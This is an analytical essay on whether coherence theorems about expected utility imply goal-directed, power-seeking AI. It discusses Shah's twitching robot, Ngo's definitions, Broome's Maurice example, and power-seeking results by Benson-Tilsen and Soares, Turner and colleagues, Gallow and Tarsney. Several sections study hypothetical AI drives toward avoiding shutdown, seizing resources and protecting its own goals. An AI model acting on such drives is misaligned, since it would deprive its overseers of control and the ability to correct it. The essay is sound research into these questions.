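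Tyler's opponents named it the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target round the bullet holes. One of them argued that the O-maximizer would have to run A to find out what A would do, label that action 1, and then perform it, so the label would play no part in the choice. Tyler replied that the labelling makes the machine a utility maximizer, and that a builder could throw A away once the new machine existed. Both points are true of the formal definition, but neither lets an observer predict what A will do next without running A or a copy of it.

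The same dispute arose in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, seven years before the 2018 debate, when Tyler cited Dewey. His opponent raised the triviality objection, answering that a leaf blowing in the wind maximizes the function of following the path determined by physics. A theory broad enough to cover the leaf makes no useful predictions, so it cannot predict what an AI will do unless someone already knows the AI's goals.

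Tyler said he was offering a modelling tool. Once an observer knows that water is optimizing a function that involves moving downhill, he can predict that it will be lower later. But that prediction comes from the particular function, which people know from watching water. The proof that some function exists would apply equally to water that flowed uphill.

His better reply was to restrict the utility functions. He noted that Omohundro had relied on von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, which is narrower than Dewey's, though he called this a red herring. He defended the claim that a wide range of simple goals leads to the drives. He argued that any claim about most goals requires putting them in some order, and he proposed starting with the simplest. He compared this to the statement that half the integers are even, which depends on how one lists them. A list with two even numbers for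 every odd one (2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3 and so on) still includes every positive integer, but two thirds of its entries are even.

His opponent did not think this rescued Omohundro, because people and other real agents do not have simple goals by any definition of "simple" that makes the argument work. Chess programs do have a simple goal and play better than any human, the opponent argued, yet they show none of the drives and would not show them even with infinite computing power. A third commenter thought the example misleading because a chess program searches future board positions and cannot represent anything else. He said a general AI with the goal of playing chess might behave quite differently, and he attributed the difference to the architecture rather than the goal. Tyler conceded that the opening of Omohundro's paper "fluffs this point" and defended the drives only for systems with general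 intelligence.

The universality argument came up again in the discussion of Loosemore's paper a year after the symposium. One participant said that an AI has a utility function even if its programmers never wrote one and don't know what it is. Another agreed that this is technically true and gave the example of Google Maps, which one can describe as gaining utility from shorter routes, but which nobody worries will blackmail the president into building a road. Its programmers could specify exactly what they wanted it to do, and people's fears about other utility functions don't apply to it.

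## The objection after 2018: every behavior maximizes some utility function

In 2018 Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, used the triviality objection differently. Tyler's opponents had used it to dismiss the claim that every agent has a utility function. Shah accepted the claim, and argued that because it is true of every agent, nobody can infer from it that an AI will be dangerous.

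*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* answers a line of reasoning that Shah thought was common among people worried about AI. The reasoning starts from Yudkowsky's conclusion that a superintelligent system will look to people like an expected utility maximizer, and adds that expected utility maximizers are dangerous. Shah's objection was to the last step. His argument runs as follows:

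1. Every behavior maximizes expected utility for some utility function over histories.
2. Some behavior is not goal-directed.
3. So a system can maximize expected utility for some function without being goal-directed.
4. The familiar reasons to fear expected utility maximizers are reasons to fear goal-directed systems, or systems built to maximize an explicit reward.
5. So coherence alone gives no reason to expect danger.

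In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez called the first three steps technically sound but said that Shah had missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

### A utility function for any behavior

Step 1 rests on a short construction. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action after each possible history. For any policy, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

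and add up the scores over all the steps. The policy itself scores 1 every time, and no other behavior can do better.

Take a robot that acts twice, going left (L) and then right (R) whatever happens.

| Actions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LL | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's actual behavior, LR, has the highest total. RR still gets a point because the robot's rule is to go right at the second step even if it had gone right at the first. (Dewey's earlier formula would give 1 to LR and 0 to everything else.) A function can be made in the same way for a robot that goes right and then left, so knowing that a robot maximizes such a function doesn't help predict which way it will turn.

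Shah thought he had seen this argument in more than one place, and the source he could name was a passage in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). That paper used the argument more hopefully, in support of a plan for alignment. The plan was to train a model on people's feedback until it could hand out rewards, and then to train an agent to earn those rewards. This can work only if some reward function leads to the behavior people want, so the paper gave a simple proof that one exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should. If H is not empty, a reward function can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Any agent that maximizes this reward will stay inside H.

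Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this settles little, since a real reward model might be too small to represent the function, need too much data to learn it, or generalize wrongly to new situations. They needed reward functions to be flexible enough to express good behavior, but Shah pointed out that the same flexibility lets the functions express any other behavior just as well. Both works cite Dewey's 2011 paper for other points, but neither credits him with the construction from his draft.

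A researcher who co-wrote the reward modeling paper commented on Shah's post that Shah's version can fail if the agent can end the episode early. Suppose a robot's rule is to press its own off switch at step 1 and, if it is still running, to go left at each of the nine remaining steps. Pressing the switch earns 1 point and ends the episode. Ignoring the switch earns 0 at step 1 but then 9 points for going left, so an agent maximizing U would stay on, unlike the robot U was meant to describe. The correction is to give the agent 0 at every step after its first departure from the policy, so that ignoring the switch earns nothing. In the table, this lowers RR from 1 to 0, and LR still scores highest.

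Shah replied that he had been assuming an episode that never ends, where either version works. Step 1 therefore holds once the function is corrected. The correction also shows how sensitive the drives are to the details of a utility function, since it removes the robot's reason to avoid its off switch.

### The twitching robot

For step 2, Shah needed behavior that nobody would call goal-directed, but he had no formal definition of the term. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he suggested that an agent is intuitively goal-directed if it searches for the action that does best by some measure of goodness, but he allowed exceptions, such as an agent that looks for actions beginning with the letter "A". His examples in the later post include that agent, a robot that only twitches, and an agent following a policy in which a random process chose the action for every history.

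All three maximize some utility function, and no trader can pump money out of them in any meaningful sense. The robot will twitch no matter what anyone offers it. Shah found it hard to say that such a machine has preferences at all, so it is unclear what exploiting it would mean. Defining its preferences as whatever it would choose after a long time to think would also give preferences to a thermostat or a rock.

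An obvious objection is that these machines are stupid, whereas the argument concerns superintelligence. Shah answered that they could be intelligent in principle. The twitching robot might contain an excellent model of the world, including knowledge of how to bring about many kinds of outcomes, that isn't connected to its motors. Someone who replies that such a machine isn't intelligent because it pursues nothing has made goals part of the definition of intelligence. Shah would then ask whether people need to build systems that are intelligent in that sense or could get the same benefits from something else.

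A better complaint is that nobody would build such a thing. Shah fully agreed, but pointed out that this is a fact about what people want from machines and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences.

One commenter still worried that if the robot were trying to make sure it would twitch in the future, it would have reason to avoid breaking down and might seek control of resources to do so. Shah accepted that a superintelligence maximizing its lifetime amount of twitching would be a threat, but his robot was only a random number generator wired to some motors. If it broke down, the function it had been maximizing all along must have assigned a 1 to breaking down at that moment.

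Another participant offered a tidier function for a robot that always twitches, in which a twitch at step t is worth 1/3ᵗ, counting from t = 0. The first twitch is worth 1, and all the later ones together are worth 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. At every step, the present twitch is worth twice as much as all the ones after it, so this robot would never skip one twitch to secure any number of others. A robot that valued every twitch equally could gain by skipping one to guard its power supply. The two robots behave identically as long as nothing threatens the power supply, so an observer who knows only that a twitching robot is coherent can't tell whether it is harmless.

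### What the theorem leaves open

Shah later added an argument for readers who found the construction too clever. Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries. In a world without chance, where an AI can predict exactly what each of its actions will lead to, every option is a single outcome. Independence and continuity then impose almost no constraints, which leaves little more than transitivity. An observer who watches the AI bring about one history can always supply a transitive ranking by putting that history first and the others in any order below it.

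If superintelligent AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a world it can predict perfectly, so an argument for danger should hold there too. Yet hardly anyone would think an AI will kill everybody just because it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. Shah concluded that the danger must lie in how the AI ranks particular outcomes, and the theorem allows any ranking. People who get stronger conclusions from the theorem have added a condition, such as that utility always rises with the agent's money.

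This objection is a good test of the claim that coherence is enough by itself. It applies less to arguments, such as Omohundro's, that combine coherence with an assumption about what the agent wants. Shah noted that Omohundro assumes goals and reasons from them to coherence. Showing that coherent systems will have goals requires an argument in the opposite direction, which Omohundro never gave.

A commenter found a similar assumption in the mathematical model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Their result about resources applies when more resources let the agent reach a strictly higher utility. The twitching robot already has the highest score its function allows, so the result doesn't apply to it.

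Others in the discussion doubted that even a goal is enough to produce the drives. One of them returned to the example of chess programs, which had never tried to close other programs on the same computer to free up memory for a better game. Someone else described how a chess program might come to do this. A program with no proper memory limit expands its search until the computer runs out, and the operating system closes other programs to make room. The freed memory lets the chess program search further and win more often, so training reinforces very wide searches early in the game. The program would be taking memory from other programs without representing them at all. The first participant thought this supported his view, because whether it happened would depend on how the program and the operating system handle memory, which a programmer could learn more easily from the code than from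 theorems about utility maximizers.

Shah treated two other common worries in the same way. One is that even a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to good histories and 0 to the rest, but someone mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst result of this small error is a sore toe. The worry makes sense for errors about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Functions built on such concepts do produce goal-directed behavior, but they are a small and special group.

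The other worry is wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal. Shah saw this as a problem for systems that maximize the sum of their rewards, regardless of how they get those rewards. He cited Dewey's argument that the problem disappears if the system judges any change to itself by the standards it had before the change.

### What Shah concluded, and what he added later

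Shah concluded only that nobody can infer that a system has goals from its intelligence alone, without further facts about the world or the people building the system. In a later exchange he restated this as a claim about danger, saying that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk without assumptions about the structure of the world or about which utility functions are possible. He said the post would have been effectively the same with that claim as its title.

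Shah did not conclude that AI will be safe. His next post took up a separate argument, that people will build goal-directed systems because they have goals and want powerful AI to help achieve them. He thought this was likely. It still mattered to him whether goal-directedness came from designers' choices or from mathematical necessity, because researchers could influence those choices. They could look for designs that do the same work without being goal-directed, or persuade other researchers not to build the dangerous kind. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he said he did not know how to build the alternative but thought it was too early to rule it out.

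Shah also made an exception that bears on the older dispute about design. He would expect a system that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it to show goal-directed behavior most of the time. A function that somebody can write down has to be fairly simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce such behavior. So it does matter whether designers put a utility function at the center of an AGI, but because such functions are simple rather than because of money pumps.

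About a year later, during LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2018, Shah wrote that he still thought the argument was sound and was somewhat sad that it was still needed. He agreed with a reviewer that the post limits which arguments for worrying about goal-directed AI are valid. He thought the arguments for AI risk might well be right, but that they rested on intuitions rather than provable theorems. The theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think.

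The same reviewer thought the title went slightly too far. He counted as a coherence argument the observation that a sensible agent won't agree to hand over unlimited dollars for nothing, and this does imply some goal-direction. Shah offered to say "coherence *theorems*" instead. He said that no theorem forbids giving money away, since he might value the other person's happiness or believe that someone more capable who shared his aims would spend the money better.

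People also disagreed about whether anyone had made the argument Shah attacked. Wei Dai thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky, who had written about "sufficiently optimized" systems, not all intelligent ones. On one of his Arbital pages, Yudkowsky gave a 75% chance that any AI powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have been under strong, general pressure to improve, which suggests he didn't regard this as a theorem. Shah answered that he had linked to Yudkowsky's essays as the best statement of a view that many people seemed to hold, and that readers came away from them with that view whether or not Yudkowsky held it. He also separated two claims he had conflated. It is true but empty to say that an intelligent system will maximize expected utility. The claim that maximizing expected utility leads by default to goal-directed behavior is substantive, but it doesn't follow from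 the mathematics, and someone could try to avoid that result by designing the utility function carefully.

Dai's reading of Yudkowsky seems to me the fairer one, in

 that Yudkowsky did state the condition. It leaves Shah's point standing, though, because pressure to improve is a fact about how AI systems come to exist, and Shah's complaint was that the argument needs such a fact.

Shah conceded that checking whether a particular system's choices are coherent can be informative if someone already knows how it would choose in many situations and what it treats as a scarce resource. When he wrote the posts, he doubted that scaling up deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error, would lead to AGI. He later thought this more likely, and so thought it more likely that powerful systems would be goal-directed, though he did not consider this settled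 even for systems trained this way.

Another commenter restated the argument in two parts. First, the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason the speaker has to give. Second, if a highly competent agent cares about outcomes, the dangerous drives follow. The commenter thought that several good reasons could be given for the first part, and that Yudkowsky had tended not to give one.

### Useful systems that satisfy the axioms

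Shah's examples are useless machines, so they are easy to dismiss. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar conclusion from examples of useful machines in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center in Oxford. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each performing a bounded task.

Drexler observed that an agent visibly violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions only if it makes choices that fit no possible utility function. An agent can't do this if it never acts, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once and so has no second choice to conflict with its first. A translation program is a fixed function from one text to another, and more knowledge will make it a better translator without giving it preferences that could be inconsistent. Drexler also imagined a car that drives wherever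 its passenger asks, with a superintelligent model advising on the steering by predicting which outcomes people would approve of.

These examples need no contrived utility function, and people would pay for them. They are less conclusive about systems that carry out long projects, because a system that acts thousands of times toward one result has many chances to act inconsistently. Drexler acknowledged that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that dangerous agent-like behavior could emerge unintentionally.

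### Ngo's two definitions

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed with Shah but thought the issue was more complicated. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one moment, including preferences between lotteries that nobody will ever offer it. Yudkowsky's prediction, however, is about how an agent's behavior will appear to observers over time. Connecting the two requires a definition of coherence for observed behavior, and Ngo tried two.

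In the first, outcomes are world states. Each state s has a fixed value u(s), and the agent always takes the action with the best prospects, so that

V(s) = u(s) + the highest expected V(s′) that any available action offers,

where s′ is the next state. In the second, an outcome is a trajectory, meaning the whole course of the universe from beginning to end.

Ngo tested both definitions on a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveler is incoherent by the first definition. If each city has a fixed value, the best plan is to go to the most valuable one and stay there, but this traveler spent $150 to end up where the trip began. By the second definition, the traveler may simply like going in circles, and no behavior is incoherent, for the reason Shah gave. Yudkowsky used a similar trip as an example of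 incoherence, so Ngo inferred that he meant the first definition. But no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states.

The first definition also excludes some ordinary aims. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person will read in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment, even in the final year, might not contain enough information to determine whether the author succeeded, since records get lost and people falsify them. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be content to play the last note with a false memory of having played the rest. Ngo added that people who want to keep promises or act honestly care about how things come about, and that Drexler's services have limits on time and resources that a single state can't express.

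The first definition then has the same weakness as the second. The traveler who returns to San Francisco is a little older and remembers the trip. This is a new state, so a utility function over states can give it a high value too, and the circular trip is no longer evidence that the traveler is inconsistent. People ignore such differences in everyday life. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, most of us would call that inconsistent, although only the second offer comes with a memory of having refused the first. But the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory.

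Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by the general point, and he rewrote the post. The new version added two more ways to interpret any behavior as coherent. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting itself. And an observer who doesn't know an agent's beliefs can always find some strange set of starting beliefs that would make its choices sensible. The traveler, for example, might have been convinced each time that a fortune was waiting in the next city.

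One could rule all this out by counting only the differences that people find important, and by requiring reasonable beliefs and not too much indifference. Ngo replied that the standard mathematical arguments would then no longer apply, because these conditions are not mathematical. He preferred to give up formal coherence as a way of predicting behavior and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly a matter of judgment.

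### Maurice's holiday

Philosophers had found the same problem decades earlier. After publishing his post, Shah read James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) and said it contained basically all of his technical points. The problem arises from describing outcomes in so much detail that two apparently identical ones count as different, which Dreier calls fine individuation.

The standard example comes from the philosopher John Broome, and Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets it out in full. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But offered a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences seem to form a circle. Maurice explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying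 home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So there are two ways of staying home, and his ranking is

home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering),

which is perfectly transitive.

Maurice's explanation is reasonable, and some others are more so. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple but, given a choice between the two apples, takes the small one to leave the big one for the host. Nobody would call the guest irrational. But the same maneuver works for every circle of preferences. Broome called this the emptiness problem, and Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses it as a threat to any attempt to protect transitivity from counterexamples in this way.

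Broome wanted to restrict the maneuver. One of his proposals counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. That may suit a theory of how people ought to choose, but it is less useful for predicting an AI, which might care about a difference that no reasonable person would care about.

Dreier proposed asking Maurice what he cares about. If he cares about what he is turning down, and would rather turn down Rome to stay home than go mountaineering, his choices are rational. If he simply hadn't noticed that his choices go in a circle, they are irrational. Maurice can never act on this preference, because mountaineering is not on offer when he turns down Rome to stay home. Dreier concluded that no behavior could ever reveal a preference of this kind. An option that someone faces on Monday is never quite the same as the one they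 face on Tuesday, so choices alone can't show that anyone's preferences are intransitive.

Mamou objected that the question doesn't separate good excuses from bad ones. He imagined Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but nothing in her story implies that she has the preference Dreier asks about. Mamou thought that decision theory can't supply the description of the options, and has to start from one that is assumed to include everything the agent finds relevant. Maurice can give that description if asked, but an observer who wants to predict an AI from its coherence must first find out which differences the AI cares about.

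## Answers that limit which utility functions count

Nobody who feared expected utility maximizers had in mind a function that gives a robot a point for twitching exactly when it twitches, so many of Shah's readers thought he had only found absurd cases that a loose definition allows. They thought the argument for AI drives still holds for any utility function worth taking seriously. To defend that view, they have to explain which functions count. Some would count only functions of world states, and others only functions simple enough to help an observer predict the system. A third group keeps every function and asks what behavior would maximize most of them. Shah answers that the axioms supply none of these restrictions, so each is an added premise that needs its own defense.

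### World states and final holdings

One commenter, like Ngo, thought Yudkowsky's essay was about world states. The fruit trader's money pump shows how restricting utility functions to world states affects an agent that can stop after any trade. Suppose a function of final holdings values an apple at 3, a cherry at 2, and a banana or a coin at 1 each. A constant function gives every outcome 0. A function of the whole history gives 1 to accepting all three offers and 0 to anything else.

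| Trades accepted | Final holdings | Holdings function | Constant function | History function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | apple, 10 coins | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| One | cherry, 9 coins | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | banana, 8 coins | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | apple, 7 coins | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The agent should refuse every offer under the holdings function. Changing the value of the fruit can't make trading around the full circle the best choice, because the agent ends with an apple either way and only the coins differ. Defenders of the coherence argument want this conclusion, but the history function reverses it.

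But the constant function is also a function of final holdings, and Ngo noted that an indifferent agent can do anything. An agent that disliked coins would have a reason to trade in a circle, since it would finish with 7 coins instead of 10. So limiting utility to world states excludes no behavior unless we also assume that the agent wants more of something it can lose. In a later discussion, a participant imagined a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care how much fake money they end up with but love to make the prices briefly show their favorite numbers. The players would ignore the many easy profits in such a market.

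Shah agreed that the intended argument was about states, but said limiting it to states assumes more than the theorem does and comes from intuition about what an AI will care about. Like Ngo, he doubted this limit would be enough unless the states were very coarse and recorded only the features people care about.

AI Impacts adds an everyday case to Ngo's and Shah's examples of people who care about histories. In this example, an airline boasts that it has money-pumped a customer, but the customer isn't worried because the trip was worth the fare.

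The commenter suggested a compromise that would let an agent care about how long it spends in each state, but only in proportion. If it prefers one hour in state A to one hour in state B, it must also prefer ten hours in A to ten hours in B. This would block the 1-or-0 construction for most behavior while still allowing much of what people want, but it would also allow the constant function. Shah repeated that his only point was that the argument needs some such intuition, and the commenter concluded that they hardly disagreed.

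### When more resources help

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their model on world states. They divide the universe into regions and add up the utilities of the regions' final states. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in region h, which could be where people live. Let u be the highest utility it can reach in the other regions without taking anything from h. Their main theorem says that every optimal strategy takes resources from h if three conditions hold:

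- The agent can extract resources from h in a way that pays for itself.
- Those resources are sufficient to carry out some plan in the other regions.
- That plan has a utility strictly greater than u.

Their own example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1. Its utility u is the number of 1s outside the region h. Suppose there are three 0s outside h and three bits inside it. If the agent leaves h alone, it can burn one of the 0s outside to flip another, so u = 1. If it burns the three bits in h, it can flip all three 0s outside, so u = 3, and it therefore burns them.

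Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent that cares mildly about h still takes h's resources if its gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference that the state of h could make to its utility.

The twitching robot fails the last condition, and so does an agent with a constant utility function, since neither can raise its score. The theorem therefore assumes an agent that could do better with more resources, and it follows easily that the agent will take more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. They also note that a real system can't search every strategy, so the model may reveal little about which strategies a particular algorithm would find.

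### Functions that help with prediction

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepted that the twitching robot maximizes a utility function but denied that this is a good way to model it. A program that predicts the robot's behavior could just print "twitch" over and over. Another program could model the world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the one that scores best on a function rewarding whatever the robot actually does. The second program would be much longer and would predict no better.

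Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as an expected utility maximizer. Program length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes the comparison of lengths by at most a fixed amount. He also gave a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to an observer if treating it as an expected utility maximizer is the observer's best way of predicting it. For example, someone playing a chess program could in principle work out its next move by hand from the source code, but would usually do better to ask what a player trying to win would do. Fernandez expected most goal-directed systems in this sense to seek computing power and avoid being turned off.

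Shah replied that the looser version is too broad. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, understand their laptops best as machines pursuing goals, but laptops aren't about to take over the world. The response to him was that a mouse should count as goal-directed but not as dangerous, and that the danger grows with the optimizing power of the observer's best model. Another commenter liked the definition but saw little practical use for it, because finding out whether a proposed AGI is best modeled as a maximizer requires working out how it would behave and comparing that with a range of maximizers. Anyone who could do this could check directly whether the AGI would deceive people.

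The researcher who had corrected Shah's construction thought that complexity could save most of the argument. A completely arbitrary policy needs a table with a separate entry for every history. If a system receives one of 10 possible observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences over 100 steps, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any buildable system must therefore treat many histories alike, which brings it closer to having preferences over states. Shah accepted the broader point, but although limits on size rule out nearly all policies, they still allow very simple ones that pursue nothing, such as that of the twitching robot, which needs only a random number generator.

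Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned the preference for efficient descriptions into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behavior. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. An agent takes the actions that best serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If an observer begins by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

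P(agent, given the actions) = G / (G + D),

where G is the average probability of the observed actions over all the goals the observer considers, and D is the same average over all the device rules.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. In the results below, a lower score means a better explanation.

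| Behavior | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, with 92% probability |

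The scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so the gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means the agent explanation makes the behavior about 940 times as probable. The slow trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's behavior, because few simple rules would have brought the triangle there at all.

These verdicts depend on the goals the observer has in mind. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The device explanation scored 64.5, better than the 92.1 for an agent with one fixed goal (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, the agent explanation's score fell to 30.3. An observer who added "run in circles" to the list of goals might likewise decide that the circling triangle was an agent. The researchers call this a relative definition of agency in their subtitle,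 and they acknowledge in the conclusion that the answer includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

A preference for short descriptions does exclude Shah's construction. Describing a robot with his utility function means writing down everything the robot would do and then adding a planner that maximizes the function, which is always longer than the description of the robot alone. But none of the four axioms limits the length of a description, so an agent can satisfy them all and still have a utility function that nobody could usefully state. For this reason, Shah considered Fernandez's post compatible with his own. He had wanted people to base their arguments for AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization, and Fernandez had done so.

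### What most reward functions favor

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) includes and counts even the strange utility functions. It studies an agent in a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities and each state carries a reward. An optimal policy is one that earns as much reward as possible.

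In a small example of this counting, an agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle in room A or room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways, and being off gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that cares only about its long-run reward does better to stay on. With 1,000 rooms instead of two, switching off would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

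Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Their theorem applies when the possibilities open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, with the states relabeled. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favor the first action as favor the second. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

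"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well the agent could do from that state on, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is independently drawn and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the higher of the two rewards averages 2/3.

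The theorems apply only to optimal agents that can see the full state of a finite world with the right symmetries. The result about shutdown also requires an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they conjecture, rather than prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. "Most" refers to a count that gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to specify good reward functions, so some rearrangements are more likely than others in a real system.

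The reward must also be assigned to states rather than histories. Suppose a robot first chooses whether to press its off switch, then tries to move left or right twice. Its history includes the attempted moves even when it is off. Four of the eight possible histories begin with shutdown, so if someone scores the histories at random, the best one is as likely to begin with shutdown as not. Turner later concluded more generally that, where the theorems apply, learning that an agent has coherent preferences over states is some evidence that it will prefer to stay alive and keep its options open, but that learning it has coherent preferences over histories is no evidence about its behavior.

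Shah said that coherence arguments have to be combined with another assumption, for example that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. One reply was that a coherence argument already specifies what the agent is coherent about, so nothing is missing. Shah thought they were only debating the word "assumption". Whatever one calls it, an observer has to decide whether the agent is coherent about states or about histories before predicting anything, and knowing that the agent is coherent doesn't help with that decision.

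### Random desires and later choices

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found much weaker effects. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. We can't expect her to like one possible world more than another, and we can't learn anything about how much she likes the rest from how much she likes one. Gallow also lets her care about her actions, not just their results. If she wants to calculate digits of π, she may dislike stopping to gather resources. He argues that real agents face such choices, and that the models of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and colleagues leave out these preferences.

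Gallow proves that when Sia, an agent with random desires, makes a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to choose either. With three or more actions, she is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value of an action that could lead to many different worlds is an average of their values, which is seldom extreme, so an action with one sure result is more often the best or the worst available. In Gallow's example, her chances of choosing each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance than other actions, and he suspects that improving her own mind would leave more.

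The effects are stronger when one choice leads to others. Suppose a new prize is on offer each day for ten days, and the game ends when Sia takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favorite, there is a nine in ten chance that she turns down the first and waits for a later one. This agrees with the result about keeping options open.

Gallow then shows that keeping options open can mean risking death. Sia can take a safe option that guarantees her survival and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are chosen at random, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Here the safe option closes off her other options, as switching off did in the example with the rooms. Whether a preference for more options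 leads to self-preservation therefore depends on what each action makes available.

Gallow does find support for another item on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, the protection of one's own goals. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. The three possible results are a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with her new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow adds that an action can be more likely than its rivals and still be unlikely, and he concludes that the effects he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

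### Power by default

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, recovers more of the original claim, measuring an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the second's range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, because it can improve on any lottery in the smaller range by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

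That last step requires the agent to prefer some outcome to another. Tarsney gives constant utility functions a probability of zero, arguing that a system indifferent to everything has no goals and hardly seems to be an agent. This rules out the function that the restriction to world states still allowed, but it does so by stipulation.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's range of possibilities includes the other's. Tarsney extends the comparison to some of these cases by relabeling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, but proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict every choice. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. The first position lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three an equal chance. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent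 that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, prefers the first position because it can rule out the worst outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers the second because it can make the best outcome more likely, which gives it an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Someone who doesn't know either agent's goals therefore can't rank the two positions by power in a way that predicts both choices.

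Apart from the case with probability 1, Tarsney doesn't calculate how much more likely an agent is to choose power. He thinks the result will be informative if future systems have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, since nearly every maximizer would find that attractive. The result may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and he is skeptical of the argument that optimization would make it do so.

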